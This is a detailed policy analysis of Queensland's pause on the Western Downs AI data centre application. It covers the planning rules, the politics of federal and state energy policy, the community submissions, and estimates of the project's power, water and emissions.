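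### The gap in the planning rules

Queensland does not define data centres as a land use, and it has no assessment category for them or detailed state standards for their energy or water use, according to Gadens. Councils classify each proposal as the closest use in their own planning schemes, typically industry or research and technology. That classification can determine the type of assessment, and therefore whether neighbours can comment and appeal. Large data centres usually go through impact assessment because of their scale.

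New South Wales has a state-level category for data centres above 15 megawatts, and the planned computing load at Western Downs is almost a hundred times that. In August 2026 New South Wales added guidelines with six principles, including investment in extra water and energy supply. It promised to take no more than 75 days to assess projects that meet them, according to Infrastructure NSW's *NSW releases data centre policy framework and guidelines* (2026). If those are calendar days, the Western Downs pause alone will last longer.

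Impact assessment already allows Western Downs Regional Council to examine water and electricity, but Queensland lacks a standard for judging them, such as how much extra demand is acceptable or who should pay for new supply.

The lack of a standard also creates a legal risk. Gadens argues that without purpose-built rules, a challenger can more easily claim that the decision-maker used the wrong criteria. This is a good practical argument for waiting, because a successful challenge to an approval could delay the developer longer than the pause. But the argument holds only if the new rules are ready when the council or the minister decides, and if they apply to this application.

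### The August 2026 law

The government had changed the law on data centres before the pause, but without setting any standards for them. On 2 June 2026 Bleijie introduced a bill that let the minister declare a project a "State strategic project". This status makes a project eligible for several kinds of help, including orders that modify how other state laws apply to it and, as a last resort, compulsory acquisition of land. The original bill did not exclude data centres from this status.

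Bleijie then moved an amendment to exclude data centres, and parliament passed the amended bill on 26 August. Under the amendment, published in Queensland Parliament's *Record of Proceedings* (2026), the minister cannot declare a project that is a data centre operated for research and development, a commercial purpose, or any other purpose added by regulation. A data centre means a building or structure used "wholly or mainly" for computing, data storage or networking services. This definition does not cover a factory with its own computer rooms, as Allens explains, but it does cover the Western Downs campus.

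Bleijie presented the exclusion as a stopgap, but the amendment has no expiry date, so lifting the exclusion would take another change to the law.

Parliament agreed to the amendment by 51 votes to 39, but it is hard to infer members' views on data centres from that result. Time for debate had run out, and the Speaker put all twelve of Bleijie's amendments to a single vote, including others on renewable energy and farmland. The farm lobby group AgForce (2026) welcomed the exclusion.

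The law excluded data centres from a fast track, but the council could still legally have approved the campus under the general planning rules at any time until the minister's direction. Gadens reads the exclusion as a sign that the government expects data centres to go through a standardised approval pathway while it develops suitable rules. That reading supports the government's claim to have been working on the problem since at least August, but does not show how far the work had progressed.

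### The dispute over renewable power

The federal government wants large data centres to pay for new renewable generation and add more electricity to the grid than they take out, so that they cover their own demand instead of competing with households for existing power.

Queensland opposed the federal plan for a data centre energy underwriting law from the start. When energy ministers met on 28 July, Queensland's David Janetzki and the Northern Territory's minister were the only two against it (Thomson, *Queensland, NT Oppose Feds' Planned Data Centre Energy Underwrite Law*, 2026). The meeting still ended with an agreement to develop electricity market rules for data centres (Argus Media, *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition*, 2026). By late August, the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, was signalling that he would legislate whether or not the states agreed.

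Crisafulli argued that a renewables requirement would drive away investment and raise power bills. He called his position "technology agnostic", meaning that data centres could also use coal and gas. Bleijie told parliament that Queensland would not give in to "Bowen the bully". He tied data centre policy to the state's energy plan, which keeps coal power for longer alongside pumped hydro and renewables.

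The dispute peaked on 26 August, when the state bill passed and Albanese met the state and territory leaders at National Cabinet. The leaders agreed to develop mandatory national standards for data centres' use of energy, water and land. The Urban Developer noted that their statement did not mention the source of the electricity.

News outlets disagreed about how much Queensland had won. InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026) reported a federal backdown, while W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) treated energy sources as unresolved. Albanese described a common position with some flexibility for different states. Queensland seems to have gained the freedom to allow coal and gas, but not an exemption from national standards on water and land. The federal legislation, planned for early 2027, should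 make this clearer.

Queensland does not oppose regulation in general. Crisafulli's alternative to the federal plan would make developers assess their social impacts and reach agreements with councils before applying. The Next Web's *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* (2026) judged this arguably stricter than the federal plan on local consent and looser on fuel. The two governments have similar positions on location, since the federal plan would also keep data centres away from homes, as well as schools and prime farmland.

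The day before National Cabinet met, Gadens expected federal requirements to be the main limit on how Queensland data centres obtained their energy, because the state had no such requirements of its own. If the federal law now makes an exception for Queensland, the state will have to write more of these rules itself.

The coverage does not mention any Queensland rule that would make a developer pay for new supply from another source, such as gas. Without one, it is hard to see how the framework would lower power prices, or even stop them rising. The Greens claimed that prices in Queensland would rise by 13 per cent if data centres could run on coal and gas (The Greens' *PM's data centre capitulation will push Queensland power bills up* (2026)). This figure should be treated with caution because the party was campaigning against the policy. In the same statement, the party called for a halt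 to data centre approvals until regulations were in place. Three months later, Bleijie ordered a temporary halt for one project, though he and the Greens want very different regulations.

### What is known about the data centre framework

As of 5 December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a draft of the framework. Information about its contents comes from news reports and politicians' remarks.

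The most recent account, Constantin's summary of the Reuters report on the pause, describes a planning framework for weighing the effects of data centres on electricity, water and local communities. According to the summary, Queensland is also finalising rules to move approval from councils to the state and to make developers show community support. The framework and these rules could be separate or parts of one package. An earlier report in The Australian, relayed by MacroBusiness' *QLD at war with Feds over data centres* (2026), also mentioned compulsory local consultation and protection of the water supply.

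Bleijie compared data centres with renewable energy projects, so the rules for those projects are the best guide to the missing details. Queensland's community benefit system covers wind farms and large solar farms. Under this system, developers must identify and address social impacts before formal assessment begins, according to the Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning's *Community Benefit Agreements Guidance* (2025).

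In December 2025 the government extended its social impact and community benefit rules to large batteries. Developers of batteries above 50 megawatts must complete a social impact assessment and sign a community benefit agreement. pv magazine Australia's *Queensland government empowers communities on battery energy storage systems* reports that the government also moved decisions on large batteries from councils to the State Assessment and Referral Agency and wrote a state code with specific benchmarks.

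If the government copies this model, "community support" may mean a signed agreement with the council rather than a vote or survey of residents. The agreement would show that the council accepted the terms, but it would be weaker evidence of what residents think. The council would lose the final decision but could bargain with the developer before the developer could apply.

The table shows the status of each rule on 5 December 2026.

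| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Council decides large data centre applications, usually after impact assessment | Law |
| Commercial data centres cannot become State strategic projects | Passed by parliament in August 2026 |
| Social impact assessment and community benefit agreement | Law for wind farms and for large solar farms and batteries; reported plan for data centres |
| State takes over approval of data centres from councils | Reported; no published draft |
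| Developer must show community support | Reported; no published draft or method of proof |
| Protection of water supply | Reported; no published limit or test |
| Distance from homes | Stated aim; no published distance |
| Coal and gas power allowed | Stated policy; federal position not final |
| National standards for energy, water and land use | Agreed in principle; federal legislation planned for early 2027 |

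### Why the pause did not come sooner

The government knew in August that it lacked suitable rules. Bleijie told parliament on 26 August that the settings for data centres were still in development, ten days after the council received the Western Downs application. He could have paused the application then, but a month later Crisafulli publicly backed the project when he announced Anthropic's lease.

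Part of the delay has a reasonable procedural explanation. A direction not to decide stops the whole assessment, so a pause in August would have held up public notification. By waiting until submissions had closed on 11 November, Bleijie let people comment first and stepped in when a council decision was closer. An early pause could also have expired before the framework was ready.

The case for waiting does not explain why Crisafulli promoted the project so confidently in September. If the government considered new rules essential then, it had good reason to warn that the campus might have to wait for them. It may have expected to finish the rules sooner, or changed its mind because of the volume of objections. Neither Bleijie nor Crisafulli appears to have explained the timing publicly.

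### Whether new rules would be fair to the developer

Zerra DC prepared its application under the existing rules and has already taken it through public notification. If the state now adds requirements, the developer could have to pay for new studies or redesign part of the campus despite having followed those rules. The change could also deter other investors. In October a climate leader quoted in The Queenslander's *Australia should 'roll out red carpet' for data centres* (2026) warned that technology companies could take their money elsewhere without clear rules and less "green tape". That warning supports finishing the framework quickly. The Business Council of Australia took a harder line, saying that developers already engage effectively with local communities (The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026)).

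The case for applying new rules is strongest for a project this large, because an approval could shape the district for decades. If the council approved the campus under the old rules, the state's largest data centre could be exempt from rules written for that kind of development. Zerra DC also has no approval yet, so changing the rules now would be less harsh than changing them after construction had begun.

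The companies also had some warning. News outlets had reported Crisafulli's plan for social impact assessments and council agreements by 25 August, about a week after Zerra DC lodged its application but three weeks before Anthropic's lease was announced. Neither company has publicly complained of unfairness, and their joint statement welcomed the pause. The statement is weak evidence that they consider new rules fair, though, because a developer that still needs the government's goodwill has little reason to criticise it.

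The government has applied new rules to existing proposals before. When it changed the rules for batteries, developers who had already applied to build ones above 50 megawatts had to complete a social impact assessment and a community benefit agreement. It had earlier taken a similar approach to solar farms. Zerra DC could face the same requirements, even though the council has already collected public submissions on its plans.

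In his reported comments, Bleijie answers such concerns only in general terms. He does not appear to have said when the framework will be ready or whether it will apply to the Western Downs application. Without those answers, Zerra DC cannot know which rules its project must meet.

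## What objectors, the council and the developer want

The community group Western Downs Says Pause, Zerra DC, Anthropic and the council's mayor all welcomed the minister's direction, but they want different things from it. Some objectors hope the campus will never go ahead, the mayor wants answers before the council decides, and the companies want an approval that lets them build.

### The objectors' case

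The group Western Downs Says Pause bases its case on a gap in the law. In a statement reported by The Queenslander, the group's Angela Prenzler said the campus was set to be one of the biggest industrial projects in Australia's history, but there was "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or reduce its impacts.

General planning law applies to the campus, so Prenzler is referring to the lack of standards specific to data centres. Without such standards, the council would have to work out its own tests for a project bigger than any other data centre in the country.

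Mistakes would also be hard to correct once Zerra DC had built the campus, while waiting for proper rules might take months. By comparison, a delay looks like a minor drawback, even to someone who thinks the campus could be a good thing.

Most of the objections concern practical effects. *Anthropic's Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (Reuters, 2026) reports that people mainly raised water use, electricity demand and prices, noise, damage to roads from construction traffic, and pressure on housing. Electricity is the most far-reaching of these concerns, while noise and traffic would almost entirely affect people living nearby. Analysts cited in *"Bowen test:" Giant data centre plan will challenge federal resolve on renewables* (Hannam, 2026) warned that the project could take up to a fifth of the state grid's power and add significantly to emissions unless the developer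 had to supply its own renewable energy.

Some critics also doubt that host communities get enough in return. Independent senator David Pocock has proposed a 5 per cent levy on data centres, which the Parliamentary Budget Office estimated would raise A$500 million by 2030, The Queenslander reported in October.

The developer, Zerra DC, accepted in a filing lodged on its behalf that a significant number of submissions "raise reasonable matters" about water, power, noise, roads, housing and the project's scale.

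### The submissions and the petition

Four figures for the opposition appear in the coverage.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 595 of 598 | Submissions opposing the project or asking for a delay | Zerra DC's filing, reported by Reuters on 20 November |
| 625 of 627 | Submissions objecting or seeking a delay | The trade outlet Energy Source & Distribution, cited by Voltgrid News on 30 November |
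| 757 | Documents on the council's website, mostly objections | Mingtiandi, cited by Voltgrid News on 28 November |
| 24,738 | Signatures on a state e-petition | Mingtiandi, cited by Voltgrid News on 28 November |

Zerra DC counted two of the three remaining submissions as supporting the project and one as neutral. Its count is more credible because the developer had no reason to exaggerate the opposition.

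Neither outlet explains why the later total is 29 higher. Submissions closed on 11 November, before either report was published, so the extra ones probably did not arrive between the reports. The council may have published some of them after Zerra DC prepared its filing, or duplicates and joint submissions may have been counted differently. The difference hardly matters, because on either count more than 99 per cent of submissions opposed the project or sought a delay. The figure of 757 is higher still, but it is a count of documents, which may not all be submissions.

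Most of the submissions arrived in the eight weeks after Anthropic was named as the project's tenant in mid-September. Only five objections had come in during the month before. The news about Anthropic probably drew attention to the project, though the formal notification period may also have prompted some of the submissions. There was already some opposition before the announcement, as the petition had been collecting signatures since August.

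### Refusal or delay

Both counts of submissions combine people who want the council to refuse the campus with people who want it to wait, and no outlet appears to have published separate figures. It is therefore unclear how many of the 595 people and groups want the project stopped and how many would accept it after a pause.

The difference affects what would satisfy them. People who think a huge data centre does not belong on farmland would still object if the developer proved that it had enough water, while those who asked for a delay have, at least in principle, named a condition for going ahead. According to Reuters, they wanted the developer to clear certain environmental hurdles first. Since submissions closed, Zerra DC has cleared the federal environmental check, which may have been one of those hurdles.

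A request for delay is awkward for a council, which must eventually approve or refuse an application. The council could seek more information, impose a condition that the developer must meet before building, or refuse the application for inadequate evidence. The minister's direction gives these submitters the delay they asked for but does not require the developer to meet any of their conditions.

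The name Western Downs Says Pause suggests that the group wants a delay, as does Prenzler's argument about missing legislation. But The Queenslander describes the petition as opposing the data centre. The group's supporters may well disagree about whether the campus should ever be built.

### What the numbers say about local opinion

Only about a third of the submissions, roughly 200, came from people living within 200 kilometres of the site, although Reuters reported in its headline that residents overwhelmingly oppose the data centre. Even 200 kilometres is a generous definition of local, since it includes Toowoomba, a city much larger than any town in the Western Downs.

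In an unrelated petition, *Compel Western Downs Regional Council to ask residents*, Cameron (2025) objected to a building planned for a park in Dalby and complained that only 747 residents, or 2 per cent of the population, had taken part in the council's survey. These figures imply a population of about 37,000, so the 200 or so nearer submissions would represent about half of 1 per cent of residents, even if each came from a different person in the Western Downs.

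The data centre petition has 24,738 signatures, equal to about two-thirds of the district's population, including children, so many of the people who signed it almost certainly live elsewhere. Cameron's petition was open to any Queensland resident, and the data centre petition probably was too.

Organised campaigns can also raise the number of submissions. Williamson (2026), in *EPBC fields tsunami of submissions on renewables-backed data centre*, reported 481 submissions on a different data centre after a campaign against its gas plans. That count may reflect opposition to gas more than to data centres. Some of the Western Downs submissions seem to have used templates from activist groups, because the news outlet Capital Brief specifically noted that one major objection did not. People who sign a template may sincerely hold its views, but their submissions all repeat the same arguments.

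The opposition still matters. People who are content with a project rarely write to the council about it, but strong, active local support for the campus would probably have produced more than two supportive submissions. People in Brisbane also have a legitimate interest in a project that could affect power prices across the state. The submissions are good evidence of what worries people and how strongly some of them feel. Finding out what share of Western Downs residents oppose the campus would take a representative survey, and no outlet appears to have reported one.

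This gap could become a practical problem for Zerra DC if Queensland makes developers show community support, as Constantin reports it plans to. The result may then depend on whose support the state counts and how it measures that support.

### QGC's objection

QGC, Shell's gas business in Queensland, made the only objection that did not follow a template. It asked the council to withhold approval until the developer guaranteed that the campus would not affect gas operations, according to Capital Brief's report of 27 November, which Voltgrid News summarised.

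QGC already operates in the district and wants the developer to show that the data centre and QGC's operations can run side by side before construction makes any conflict permanent. In Queensland, one company can hold the rights to gas beneath land that someone else owns. A large campus could make it harder for a gas company to reach its wells or pipelines, or restrict where it puts new ones. The summary does not identify which of QGC's operations are at risk.

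QGC said it was "willing to work constructively" with Zerra DC, the council and government agencies, and it is not asking for a refusal. Shell said it did not generally oppose data centres. A private agreement between QGC and Zerra DC might settle the matter, as might a condition on the approval.

Zerra DC has its own reason to reach an agreement. It proposes to meet most of its construction water needs with treated water from nearby gas operations, so it may need the cooperation of QGC's industry, though not necessarily of QGC itself.

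The pause for new rules may not resolve QGC's objection, because the reported plans for the state's data centre framework cover electricity, water and community support but do not mention conflicts with gas production. If its objection meets the formal requirements, QGC could also appeal against a council approval, and it could afford a long court case much more easily than a group of residents could.

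### The council's position

Mayor Andrew Smith backed the pause on 1 December. The Queenslander reported that he wanted the right questions asked. He said the community deserved confidence that people properly understood the potential impacts and that "appropriate solutions are proposed before a decision is made".

Smith's reference to solutions suggests he thinks the developer might solve the problems. He has good reason not to go further, because the council may still have to decide the application. If the mayor backed or opposed it in advance, the losing side would have grounds to claim that the council had prejudged it.

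The council is used to large energy projects and generally wants them. Western Downs Regional Council's *Major Developments in the Western Downs* promotes the district as "The Energy Capital of Queensland" and lists its coal, gas, solar, wind, battery and hydrogen operations. It says major projects bring investment and jobs, help local businesses, improve infrastructure and can leave lasting benefits "when planned with community in mind". The council also recognises that large construction projects have cumulative impacts. Several projects at once can strain housing and roads far more than any one of them would alone, a particular concern in a district that already has so many.

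The council may want the investment and still doubt that it has enough information to approve the project, which would help explain why it seemed keen on the campus in September and welcomed a pause in December. Water is also a sensitive subject locally. Earlier in 2026 the state gave the council A$4.17 million for what The Urban Developer called critical water infrastructure for Dalby.

The pause also helps Smith politically, because it lets the council put off the decision for a few months. Approving the campus now would go against nearly every submission the council had received, while refusing it would turn away A$32 billion of investment and probably prompt an appeal from the developer. In his reported comments, however, Smith supported only the pause and did not ask the minister to take the decision away from the council.

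### Other councils' call for a halt

Several councils in New South Wales and Victoria want a much broader pause than one on a single application. Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026) reported that, during two days of Senate committee hearings in September, they called for moratoriums on data centre development until the planned national standards were in force.

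Rochelle Flood, deputy mayor of Lane Cove in Sydney, told the committee that the planning system was "ill-equipped" to keep very large data centres away from homes and natural areas. She cited Project Mars, a data centre proposed by the property company Goodman Group, which she said would be about 16 metres from the nearest home and 160 metres from a primary school. Heather Champion, a councillor from Wingecarribee in the New South Wales Southern Highlands, also wanted approvals to stop until regulations were in place. The Melbourne councils of Maribyrnong, Hume, Brimbank and Melton made the same request the next day. Some other councils said they did not oppose data centres and saw economic benefits in them.

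Information Age does not name Western Downs among the councils that called for a halt. Lane Cove objected mainly to how close the buildings would be to homes, whereas the Western Downs site is on farmland. But the councils' broader argument applies in both places, because each council has to deal with a new kind of development before governments have written rules for it.

A moratorium would probably delay the Western Downs campus longer than the minister's direction would. The federal government plans to introduce its legislation in early 2027, about when the 60 business days end, and the standards might not take effect until well after that.

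Toowoomba Regional Council, which borders the Western Downs, has chosen a narrower approach. w.media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* (2026) reports that councillors voted unanimously on 18 August to have staff draft a policy banning the use of drinking water to run data centres connected to the council's supply network. The draft is due by February 2027. Deputy mayor Rebecca Vonhoff said the council wanted to get ahead of development instead of reacting to each application. Such a rule would limit drinking water use without stopping every project, and developers could design for it, but it would not address electricity, noise or housing.

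### The case for the campus

Zerra DC and Anthropic argue that if Australia is going to build large AI data centres, it should build them in places like the Western Downs. In a joint statement in The Queenslander, they called the region one of the best places in the country for AI infrastructure.

The location supports that claim. The site is next to the coal-fired Kogan Creek Power Station, according to The Urban Developer, and near the Braemar substation. Zerra DC says the surrounding region has about 5.4 gigawatts of generation and storage capacity. Building close to a major substation should reduce the need for new power lines, which often attract opposition. Far fewer people live near the site than near a data centre in suburban Sydney or Melbourne.

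The companies' main promise to residents is work, which they described in a statement as "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". AAP's report of the statement gives no number of jobs, which is a serious weakness in the local case for the project. The planned 1,500-unit workers' village suggests a large construction workforce, but a data centre generally needs far fewer people to run than to build. Without separate figures for construction and permanent jobs, residents cannot tell how many long-term careers the project would provide.

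Zerra DC has been more specific about some of the objectors' concerns:

- On electricity, it says it will pay the full cost of connecting the campus to the grid. The power would come from the national electricity market, and Zerra DC says it is working with the state government and Powerlink, which runs Queensland's high-voltage network.
- On water, it says it will cool the buildings entirely with air, avoiding the evaporative cooling that makes some data centres heavy water users. The application puts daily use at about 16.5 kilolitres once the campus is complete, or very roughly what 30 or 40 households use. Rainwater would be the preferred source, with recycled water and an existing dam as supplements.
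- On housing, the workers' village would keep much of the construction workforce out of the local rental market.

These commitments leave some gaps. Paying for a grid connection does not fund new power stations, and objectors worried about prices are mostly concerned with whether there will be enough generation. Voltgrid News reports that Zerra DC has not ruled out building its own gas generation on the site, which could reduce demand on the grid but add to local emissions and noise. The water figures come from the developer's own modelling and are not all consistent, since another of its estimates has the first building alone using 21 kilolitres a day. The village would help during construction, but the coverage mentions no housing for permanent staff.

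Ayres and Charlton announced Anthropic's agreement with the federal government in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*. That agreement is more general, and Zerra DC, which would build the campus and connect it to the grid, is not a party to it.

The companies have avoided a public dispute with their opponents. A later version of Reuters' story on the submissions quoted a Zerra DC spokesperson as saying that the submissions "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops". The developer said it was expanding its community engagement and would report on the changes the public wanted. Anthropic declined to comment at the time. Ten days later, the two companies issued the joint statement welcoming the pause.

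Zerra DC's reported comments describe a process for listening to residents. It would have made a stronger case by naming a change it had already made in response to the submissions, such as a noise limit or a different truck route. It may announce changes during the pause.

### The industry's argument about delay

Australia's data centre industry and its supporters argue that delay does harm even when a project eventually goes ahead. They say developers and their tenants can build in other countries, which become more attractive the longer uncertainty lasts. In its October submission to a federal inquiry, the Business Council of Australia warned that without clear and nationally consistent rules, investment would increasingly "flow to other jurisdictions". It compared data centres with roads, ports and the electricity grid, and said losing them would reduce Australia's productivity and AI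 capability, according to The Queenslander.

Anthropic has alternatives. Voltgrid News reports that Anthropic has a lease in Kentucky and is in talks over a campus in Edmonton, Canada, among other sites. Zerra DC is in a weaker position because its plans depend on this land and on keeping its first tenant.

Constantin cites forecasts that Australia's data centre capacity will grow from about 1.6 gigawatts to 3.9 gigawatts by 2030. The computing load planned for the Western Downs equals more than 60 per cent of that growth, so a long delay to the project could noticeably affect the national total.

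Two recent cases show how much money a developer can lose. In September, Goodman scrapped a Sydney data centre worth about A$1.2 billion, probably Project Mars, after a public backlash. On 22 September, Goodman's Ben McGilp had told the Senate committee that the company expected to change the design and would decide what to do next by the end of the year. In October, shares in NextDC, a Brisbane-based data centre operator, fell by more than 40 per cent after community opposition led the energy network company Jemena to pause work on power lines for NextDC's M3 data centre on the outskirts of Melbourne.

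These cases are good evidence that opposition is expensive, but weaker evidence against a government pause. Neither company's problems were caused by a minister pausing to write better rules. McGilp told the committee that Goodman had thought its project was "a complying development" and that the community obviously disagreed. A developer can follow the existing rules and still lose the project if those rules do not address people's objections. Jemena's decision shows that local opposition can also delay a data centre through the infrastructure it depends on.

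A short pause that produced clear rules might therefore help Zerra DC more than a quick approval followed by years of protests and appeals. The industry's warning is much stronger against a pause with no clear end, because investors can plan around a three-month wait more easily than around rules with no publication date.

The Business Council wants existing state and council processes to keep assessing data centres, which would not require a halt. It proposes a single point of entry to coordinate those processes and no separate federal process.

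### Where the parties disagree

All sides say they want the community to have a say and the developer to deal with the project's impacts. Their real differences are over three things:

- **How much is known about power and water.** Zerra DC presents air cooling and a developer-funded grid connection as answers to the main concerns. Many objectors do not accept that the developer's own figures are enough, and the mayor wants the impacts properly understood before a decision.
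- **Who should decide.** QGC took its objection to the council, while Prenzler appealed to the state government to listen to locals. The mayor has not offered to give up the council's role, and the companies say they are happy to work with both. The Business Council wants to keep state and council processes, while the councils seeking a moratorium want national standards to come first.
- **How long it should take.** Zerra DC plans to bring its first building into service in 2027, so it needs a decision soon. QGC would wait for a guarantee, and Western Downs Says Pause points to legislation that does not yet exist. For people who oppose the campus outright, no length of pause would be enough.

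## Whether the effects on electricity and water are known well enough to decide

The public evidence on water is nearly good enough for a decision, but the evidence on electricity is not. Bleijie named both subjects in his direction. Zerra DC's water figures need correcting, but however they are interpreted, the finished campus would use little water on site. Its electricity demand would be very large even for a whole state, and no outlet appears to have reported a study of its effect on Queensland's grid or power prices.

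Most of the available detail on electricity and water comes from technical reports that consultants wrote for the application. The coverage doesn't mention an information request from the council or a response from a referral agency on either subject, though such documents would normally appear on the council's public register. EconoTimes reported on 20 November that Queensland authorities were still assessing the effects on water. The federal check did not cover water use or power demand.

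### The two power figures

The 1.44-gigawatt figure is the planned computing load of four 360-megawatt buildings, excluding cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The 3.24-gigawatt figure that Howland reports is the maximum demand of a whole site, including all three.

The two figures also describe campuses of different sizes. w.media found the source of the larger one in an infrastructure report by the engineering firm HDR, which is part of the application. HDR's electrical design has six buildings, with a computing load of 2.16 gigawatts and a total demand of 3.24 gigavolt-amperes. (Engineers use volt-amperes to size cables and transformers. The power a site actually consumes, in watts, is the same or slightly lower.)

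The gap therefore has two causes of equal size. Going from four buildings to six multiplies the load by 1.5, and adding cooling and other equipment multiplies it by 1.5 again:

1.44 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.24

If the second ratio also holds for the four buildings before the council, they would demand about 2.16 gigawatts together. EconoTimes gives the same figure for the project's possible electricity demand. Real Estate Source reports that the first phase also includes a 540 megavolt-ampere substation. That capacity is exactly 1.5 times the computing load of one building. Confusingly, 2.16 gigawatts is both the computing load of six buildings and the probable maximum demand of four.

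An extra 50 per cent is a lot for a new data centre. It is probably a design maximum that allows for spare capacity and the hottest days, when air cooling needs the most power, so average demand should be lower.

w.media asked Urbis, the consultancy behind the application's economic assessment, whether the six-building design was a planned expansion or an inconsistency, but its article gives no answer. If Zerra DC does plan six buildings, the council has good reason to ask now whether the grid could supply them all.

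### The campus compared with Queensland's demand

Queensland uses around 170 gigawatt hours of electricity a day, according to MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026). That is an average of about 7.1 gigawatts. Demand peaks on hot summer evenings, and recent records have been around 11 gigawatts.

The computing load alone would equal about 20 per cent of the state's average demand, or 13 per cent of its peak. A total demand of 2.16 gigawatts would be about 30 per cent of the average and just under 20 per cent of the peak. *Bowen test* (Hannam 2026) reports analysts' warning that the project could take up to a fifth of the state's grid. This is plausible, since a fifth matches either the computing load as a share of average demand or the total load as a share of peak demand.

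The computing load also equals 90 per cent of the 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity now operating in Australia, but data centres usually draw much less power than their capacity. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the main eastern grid, puts data centres at around 3 per cent of that grid's demand in 2025–26, according to the Climate Council's *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right*. That is an average of roughly 0.6 or 0.7 gigawatts, less than half the national capacity. An AI campus may run closer to its limit because its chips are too expensive to leave idle.

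A simple calculation turns the computing load into yearly energy:

- 1.44 gigawatts × 8,760 hours in a year = about 12,600 gigawatt hours, or 12.6 terawatt hours
- 170 gigawatt hours × 365 days = about 62 terawatt hours, Queensland's yearly use
- 12.6 ÷ 62 = about 20 per cent

This is an upper bound for the computers, because it assumes that all four buildings run at full load all year. The actual load will vary and arrive in stages. The whole site could use more than this, because it also needs power for cooling. The table repeats the calculation for other loads. It treats volt-amperes as watts, which slightly overstates the two whole-site figures.

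| Load | Power | Yearly energy at constant full load | Share of Queensland's present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First building, computers only | 0.36 GW | 3.2 TWh | 5% |
| Four buildings, computers only | 1.44 GW | 12.6 TWh | 20% |
| Four buildings, whole site (estimate) | 2.16 GW | 18.9 TWh | 30% |
| Six buildings, whole site | 3.24 GW | 28.4 TWh | 46% |

MacroBusiness estimates that the finished campus could use up to 47 gigawatt hours a day. That is about 17 terawatt hours a year, or 28 per cent of Queensland's present electricity use, which is a believable maximum for four buildings. The last row is for a campus that nobody has asked the council to approve.

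Comparisons with households are less useful. MacroBusiness equates the campus with 1.5 million homes, while Greenpeace, quoted by Howland, says it would use more energy than six million homes. Greenpeace seems to have used the 3.24-gigawatt figure, and the two also assume very different amounts of electricity per home.

### Where the electricity would come from

The campus would connect to the grid at the Braemar substation, about 600 metres south of the site. It would have its own high-voltage switching stations, at 275 and 330 kilovolts, and smaller substations to feed the buildings. The network company, Powerlink, would have to study whether the Braemar substation and the lines beyond it can carry another 2 gigawatts, because the short distance does not show that they can. The coverage mentions no such study.

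According to w.media, the application proposes to phase in the data centre's electricity supply, using nearby generation and capacity on the transmission network. The Kogan Creek coal station and several gas-fired stations, including Braemar, Braemar 2 and Darling Downs, are close to the site, but all of them already supply other customers. Gas-fired stations are often idle when demand is low, so they could run for longer, but they would burn more fuel, and their power usually costs more than power from coal, wind or solar.

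The batteries and backup generators would not change this much. Batteries can smooth sudden changes in the load and keep the computers running until the generators start, but they do not produce energy. The generators are for power cuts, and the coverage does not give their number or fuel type. AirTrunk's planned 1.2-gigawatt campus in western Sydney would have 846 diesel generators, according to Information Age's *Concern over Australia's most power-hungry data centre*. At the same ratio of generators to capacity, Kogan would have about a thousand. They would use little fuel in a normal year, but their noise during testing could matter to neighbours.

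On-site gas generation, which Zerra DC has not ruled out, would make a much bigger difference. But it probably could not supply the first building in 2027, since the Climate Council puts the wait for new gas turbines at five years or more. The Climate Council campaigns against gas and may overstate the wait, but even half that time would run past Zerra DC's opening date.

State minister Dale Last says in 4BC's *QLD secures energy win for data centers despite Canberra pushback* (2026) that the August agreement between governments leaves the developer free to use existing power sources.

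### The effect on power prices

The available price estimates cover the whole data centre industry. Without a renewable energy requirement, Queensland's wholesale electricity prices would rise 14 per cent by 2035, according to the Climate Council's *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble*. Wholesale costs make up around 40 per cent of a typical household bill, so this rise would add 5 to 6 per cent to it if retailers passed on the full increase.

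The Climate Council's figure of 14 per cent for Queensland relies on 2025 price modelling by the consultancy Baringa and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), a federal investment body. The CEFC's *Getting the balance right* forecasts that Australia will have between 2.2 and 3.2 gigawatts of operating data centre capacity in 2035, most of it in Sydney and Melbourne and little in Queensland. The Western Downs computing load would be roughly half of that national total. The rise in Queensland could therefore be larger than 14 per cent if nobody builds new supply for the campus.

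It could also be smaller. AEMO now counts at least 225 proposed data centres, and the Climate Council does not expect developers to build them all. A price estimate for Queensland needs a forecast of which projects will go ahead. Modelling the state's market with and without this campus would help a decision-maker far more than a national average.

### The emissions estimate

The Climate Council's *POLLUTION PIPELINE* (2026), produced with Carbon Zero Initiative, ranks the campus as Australia's most polluting data centre proposal. It covers nine large proposals, seven that would use the grid and two with dedicated gas power stations. It estimates that the Western Downs campus could add 8.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, more than Queensland's Stanwell coal power station. The nine together could add 39.7 million tonnes.

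These are modelled figures for a future in which developers do not match their demand with new renewable energy and storage. Most of the emissions would come from power stations supplying the grid. The Climate Council calls its comparison with coal stations "illustrative only", because it sets the stations' reported direct emissions for 2024–25 against mostly indirect emissions modelled for 2035.

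The Climate Council's estimate of 8.3 million tonnes of emissions depends heavily on how much power the campus uses and how clean the grid is by 2035. If the campus uses 12.6 terawatt hours, the estimate works out to about 0.66 tonnes per megawatt hour, close to the recent average for Queensland's coal-heavy grid. If it has six buildings running at full load, it would use 28.4 terawatt hours, and the figure falls to 0.29 tonnes. The Climate Council elsewhere describes the campus as using up to 3.24 gigawatts, but its emissions estimate is reasonable for a much smaller load. For four buildings, the estimate would be too high only if the grid became considerably cleaner or the computers ran well below capacity.

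The data centre industry objects to this kind of calculation. Information Age's *Energy vampires* reports that Belinda Dennett, head of the lobby group Data Centres Australia, said an earlier Greenpeace report misrepresented the "causal relationship" between data centres and emissions. She argued that the same logic would condemn electric cars and household electrification, which also add to demand on the grid. But those usually replace petrol or gas, while most of the demand from a new AI campus would be additional. Dennett also argued that companies would otherwise run less efficient computers in their own basements. That argument is stronger for ordinary business computing than for Anthropic, which would be more likely to rent a data centre in another country.

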